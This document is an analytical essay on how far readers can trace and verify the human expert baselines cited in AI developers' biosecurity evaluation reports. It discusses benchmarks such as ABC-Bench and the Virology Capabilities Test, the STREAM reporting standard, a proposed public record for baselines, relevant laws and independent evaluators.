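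The custodian could reasonably vet someone strictly before letting them read a working method for getting past DNA screening, but confirming identity should be enough for someone who wants to recalculate a median. The custodian could keep that person's name private if they preferred. An applicant with no institution could also send in code for the custodian to run on the data.

NIH posts the projects it approves. A baseline custodian could also post the projects it refuses, with the reason and, if the applicant agrees, the applicant's name. Anyone could then see whether the custodian was turning away the builder's critics.

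## Can a reader trace a baseline cited in a developer's report?

Usually only part of the way. A reader can often find out which test a human score belongs to, and sometimes which study produced it, but can rarely confirm the number or that it suits the test the model took. Tracing a baseline involves three checks:

- **Source:** does the study exist, and can a reader find it?
- **Number:** do the study's data give the cited figure?
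- **Fit:** did the people take the same version of the test as the model, under similar conditions?

A figure can pass the source and number checks and still mislead. Suppose a model report correctly cites the 30% mean from Hanna's group, who wrote out their answers, but the developer gave its model a multiple-choice version. The model's score and the 30% then come from different tests.

### ABC-Bench: reports before the study

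Liu and colleagues cite four model reports from 2025 that refer to ABC-Bench tasks. Anthropic published one on Claude 4 in May, and OpenAI published one on ChatGPT agent in July and two more in August. The paper describing the benchmark's human experts came out in June 2026.

In the May report, Anthropic gave no human score for Screening Evasion. It set an absolute threshold instead. For at least one of ten pathogens, a model had to design DNA that could be assembled and would evade several screening methods. No model met both requirements. In July, OpenAI also gave no human score when it reported that ChatGPT agent got a perfect score on Fragment Design in nearly every run.

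A reader in the summer of 2025 therefore had no baseline to trace in either case. This mattered little for Anthropic's result, because a design that evades screening is dangerous whether or not a biologist could have produced it. OpenAI's result was harder to interpret, because a perfect score could mean either that the task was easy for anyone with the right training or that the agent had outperformed most specialists. The experts' later average of 0.33 suggests that the agent had outperformed most of them.

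Before the full paper came out in 2026, Liu and colleagues did give a human figure in an abstract for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. They put the experts' average across the tasks at 24%. The averages in the full paper work out to about 25%, and rounding could only just account for the difference.

Other details changed more. In the abstract, the model Grok 3 outperformed 100% of the experts on Fragment Design, but in the 2026 paper even a perfect score beats only 11 of 12. An expert with a perfect score may have joined the sample, or SecureBio may have rescored the answers or treated ties differently. The abstract also has Grok 3 outperforming 60% of the experts on the robot task. That figure fits a group of ten but not the nine listed in the 2026 paper, which is another sign that an expert may have dropped out of the count.

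These discrepancies are small, but the ABC-Bench human baseline has two versions, so anyone who cites it should say which one they mean.

The 2026 figures also don't fit every later use of the benchmark. Reflection AI ran Fragment Design for its November 2026 report on Beam and gave no human score. That was probably the right choice, because the scoring differed. Liu and colleagues award partial credit for each criterion a submission meets, while Reflection AI passes an attempt only if it meets all four criteria. If the reconstruction of the experts' scores is right, one expert out of 12 had a perfect score and four had about 0.75, so under all-or-nothing scoring the experts' average could fall from 33% to about 8%. Putting the published 0.33 next to Beam's 82% pass rate would have greatly overstated the experts' performance under Reflection AI's scoring.

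### One virology test, several human scores

The Virology Capabilities Test has a longer history in model reports, and its human score changes from one to another.

| Report | Version of the test | Human score | Source given for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4, May 2025 | Pick every correct statement | 22.1% | SecureBio's paper |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 350 questions, multiple choice | 40% | None |
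| Reflection AI, Beam, November 2026 | 107 text-only questions from the July 2026 release, pick every correct statement | 21.1% | "Experts", with no study named |

Anthropic's use of the figure is the best supported, because Anthropic names the study and tested its model in the same answer format the experts used. The remaining mismatch is that each expert answered only questions in their own field, while the model answered all of them. Readers can check the figure only against the published average, because the individual scores are not public.

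OpenAI's 40% baseline is much harder to trace. OpenAI wrote that all the models it tested scored above the "average human baseline (40%)", but did not say who the people were or who tested them. A reader with both reports would find two different expert averages, 22% and 40%, for virology questions from the same organisation.

The answer format may explain the difference. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI used a preliminary version of the test for its earlier report on o3, with one correct option per question. That format is much easier, and the model scored 59% in it, compared with 44% in the one SecureBio recommends. People would presumably do better too, so 40% may be a fair average for the easier version. But OpenAI did not say whether experts took that version or someone converted their answers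 from the harder one.

Mixing the formats would distort the comparison. In the recommended format, o3 scored 44%, about twice the experts' average of 22%. If a report compared o3's 59% on the easier version with that 22%, o3 would appear to score 2.7 times as high as the experts. Using 40% instead would give a ratio of about 1.5.

Even careful outsiders can mix scores from different versions of a test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had no human scores, so Reed and colleagues added some from published studies to show readers what was missing. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on three more. But on the virology test, the model took an easier version than the experts did. Reed and colleagues note this in the chart's caption, which anyone copying the chart could easily leave out.

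Figures also pass through several sources. Ho and Berg took data for two LAB-Bench tests partly from another researcher's compilation and partly from Anthropic's Claude 4 report. Anthropic had relied on the human baselines that came with the benchmark. An error or format change at any step could carry over into every later chart.

The description of the experts can also change when a developer cites a baseline. In an account of its Frontier Red Team's work, Anthropic says Claude went from underperforming "world-class experts" on this test to comfortably exceeding them. Readers can't tell from SecureBio's website whether its virologists are world-class, though some may well be.

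Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 still uses 0.221 as its threshold. Readers who know the test will recognise this as SecureBio's 2025 figure, but the test has since shrunk from 322 questions to 279. If Anthropic moves to the July 2026 release and keeps the old threshold, it will be comparing its models with people who took a different test.

### Did the experts see Beam's questions?

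Reflection AI also gave Beam all 100 questions in the July 2026 release of HPCT, the test on human pathogens, and cited SecureBio's human baseline of 31% for comparison. It says this baseline reflects "expert-specific question subsets". So the typical expert did not see all the questions that Beam answered, and Reflection AI doesn't say which release those subsets came from.

The novice uplift study had already reported the 31%, so the figure probably predates the release. OpenAI's July 2025 report also describes HPCT questions that at least one human expert had answered correctly, so SecureBio had some experts' answers a year before the release that Beam took. A reader would need the assignment table and both releases to tell how much the questions have changed since.

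The answer would probably not affect the comparison for Beam. Beam scored 61%, so the experts would have had to do about twice as well on the new questions to match it. The human score also had little influence on Reflection AI's decision, because the company rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" on the grounds that the model adds little to what other downloadable models can already do.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that relying on comparisons with other models can have a ratchet effect, in which each new model looks acceptable next to the last one while models as a group become more dangerous. A human baseline can guard against this because people's abilities change slowly, but only if readers still know which set of questions it was measured on.

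Claims that a model beat every expert are harder to trace than claims about an average, because one person's score can make them true or false. In April 2026, SecureBio noted that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had outscored all the experts on World Class Biology except one, who had answered only two questions. Two months later, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* stated that the next model scored 68% on that test and beat every expert on all four knowledge tests, but the summary doesn't mention the expert who answered only two questions.

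GPT-5.6 Sol may have outscored that person, who must have scored above 53%. But the person answered only two questions, so if the graders gave no partial credit, the score must have been 100%, which no model can beat. In that case, SecureBio must have either excluded the person or left the exception out of its summary. Excluding someone with so few answers would be sensible, and a one-line note would let readers see that the group had changed.

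### Baselines that developers commission

Developers sometimes pay for their own baseline study. This can give them a baseline that fits their test, but the model report may then be the only public account of the study.

A reader can only partly trace OpenAI's human baseline for ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about laboratory protocols. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions so that test-takers had to write their answers. The existing expert average of 79% no longer applied, so OpenAI had 19 scientists take the new version. All had doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and a "consensus" baseline was 54%. A reader knows the scientists' qualifications and that they answered the same rewritten questions as the models. But in its report, OpenAI does not explain how it calculated the consensus figure or give the individual scores needed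 to check the median.

A reader may also need to trace the model's score. OpenAI had earlier reported 43% for a version of o3 with web browsing, one point above the experts' median. In the July report, after further work to remove contaminated results, OpenAI gave a lower score, and every model was below the median, which had not changed.

That answer could affect safeguards. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety testing of gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights. The model exceeded the baseline on three of four biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so METR thought that test was especially important to whether OpenAI would classify the model's capability as "High". METR urged OpenAI to run more checks on it. OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones. An outside reviewer can therefore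 identify the most important baseline and ask for better evidence before a release.

Checking the baseline in Anthropic's Claude 4 report would take far more data. The consultancy Deloitte wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and three groups answered them in the summer of 2024: people with general science degrees, people with degrees in the field, and people with doctorates in it. Anthropic would have considered its threshold reached if a model did at least as well as the experts on 27 questions. Claude Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17. To check that count, a reader would need the experts' result on every question, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of experts. It warns that human grading made the scores unreliable.

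One figure can't be traced to a study because there was no study. Anthropic wrote that a set of "creative biology" questions did not yet have a human baseline, and that SecureBio's researchers expected experts to score about 10%. Claude Opus 4 averaged 45%. Anthropic labelled the 10% as an expectation, so nobody should mistake it for a measurement, but someone copying it into a chart could easily leave out the label.

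### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, would prevent several of these problems. It has three criteria for reports that use a human baseline, each with a minimum requirement and a higher one for full credit.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | How many there were, their fields, and their education or experience | How they were found, and any likely bias |
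| Their results | A suitable summary, such as the mean | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and differences from the model's test |
| Their conditions | The time limit and permitted resources | Incentives, the time people actually spent, and any problems |

All these details must appear in the model report itself, even if another organisation ran the baseline or has described it elsewhere. OpenAI could not meet the standard by writing "40%" and leaving readers to look for the study. An attestation is enough for details too sensitive to publish.

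A report that leaves out human scores must explain why and offer another way to interpret the results. McCaslin and colleagues accept cost, legal obstacles and safety as reasons. They also accept leaving out the scores when models already far outperform people on the test.

Two of STREAM's eight authors, Samira Nedungadi and Seth Donoughe, work at SecureBio and also wrote the ABC-Bench paper. They know what a test builder can realistically disclose, but they also have an interest in a standard that builders find easy to meet. STREAM does not require individual scores, the number of people excluded or the date of the baseline, so a report could get full credit on all three criteria without mentioning that the experts took the test two years earlier.

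Reed and colleagues compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, then all three authors settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. Of 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report and another 8 were only partly met. No report met the remaining 7, which included giving a sample question and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

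Individual tests did worse than those totals suggest. The best-reported test in OpenAI's document at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and the best in Anthropic's met 11 of 23. No test in Google DeepMind's report met more than 5 of 19. The missing details were often already public. Reed and colleagues note that a developer could fill some gaps by copying the number of questions or the human scores from the benchmark's own paper.

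The comparison has limits. All three analysts had helped write STREAM, and the reports came out before it did. The analysts also chose companies that were already among the most open, so the average developer's reporting was probably worse. They thought reporting was becoming more detailed over time and recommended repeating the comparison on newer models.

### A public record for each baseline

Controlled access would let approved analysts check the number and the fit. But most readers of a model report will never apply for access, so they need something they can look up in a minute.

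A short public record could do this without revealing a question or naming an expert. The example below uses Hanna's group and assumes the organisation excluded the person who scored 65%.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | HB-017, version 2 |
| Test | Molecular biology test, March 2026 release, 100 questions, written answers |
| People | 5 molecular biologists with doctorates, recruited through a freelance site |
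| Questions | 20 per person, matched to their field |
| Conditions | April 2026; five hours; web search but no AI; fixed payment |
| Exclusions | 1 person, for using a chatbot |
| Result | Mean 21%, median 20%, from 4 people |
| Later releases | September 2026: 81 questions unchanged, no new experts |
| Underlying data | Name of the custodian, with the file's fingerprint and its date |
| Log of checks | June 2026: an outside analyst confirmed the mean and agreed with the exclusion |

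A developer would then cite "HB-017, version 2, mean of 4 people" next to the 21%. If the organisation later corrected a score, it would publish version 3 and keep version 2 online, so that readers of older reports could still find the figures cited in them.

The line about later releases would solve the problem with Beam's human scores. For HPCT, SecureBio would only have to state how many of the 100 questions in the July 2026 release were unchanged from those the experts had answered. It could also give the experts' average on the unchanged questions, and a developer could report its model's score on those questions.

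To keep the excluded person's score private, the record should not give the mean both with and without it. The analyst could instead write in the log that a model that scored 50% would beat the mean either way, which is what most readers want to know.

The builder would write most of the record, so a dishonest or careless builder could still get it wrong. Others can add only to the log, which should include failed checks. If the log is empty, readers know that nobody independent has confirmed the figure. Builders could start without waiting for a custodian, since most already know everything in the other fields.

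### What the law requires

The main laws and codes make developers report on their safety tests, but they don't set out what to disclose about a human baseline.

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models give the EU's AI Office a model report that describes their evaluations and the results. They have to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The AI Office could ask where the 40% figure came from, but the public might never see it.

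California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent of third-party involvement. They may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban might cover a developer that knowingly compared its model with people who took a different test, but it would not cover one that cited a correct figure without a source.

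New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to replicate the procedure, which is close to what a reader would need to trace a baseline. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the bill brought it much closer to California's law.

### Evaluators with inside access

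Some outsiders can now see more than any published report contains. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI made agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. These evaluators can publish their own findings, although both companies can redact some information.

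If a baseline is within the scope of their work, these evaluators could check how the developer tested the model, including which release of a test it ran, in which format, and how many questions the model refused. They could also check baselines the developer commissioned, such as the scores of OpenAI's 19 scientists, if the company still has them. METR is well placed to do this, since it has run many baselines itself and has already reviewed OpenAI's use of ProtocolQA.

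An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI would still have to ask SecureBio for the scores behind the 22.1% and the 31%, because those scores belong to SecureBio. SecureBio has the experts' records and often tests models before release, so it could do all three checks, but it would be checking its own work. Alternatively, an evaluator inside the developer could confirm what the model was given, while a second analyst, with access through a custodian, confirmed what the experts were given. Both could enter their findings in the same public log.
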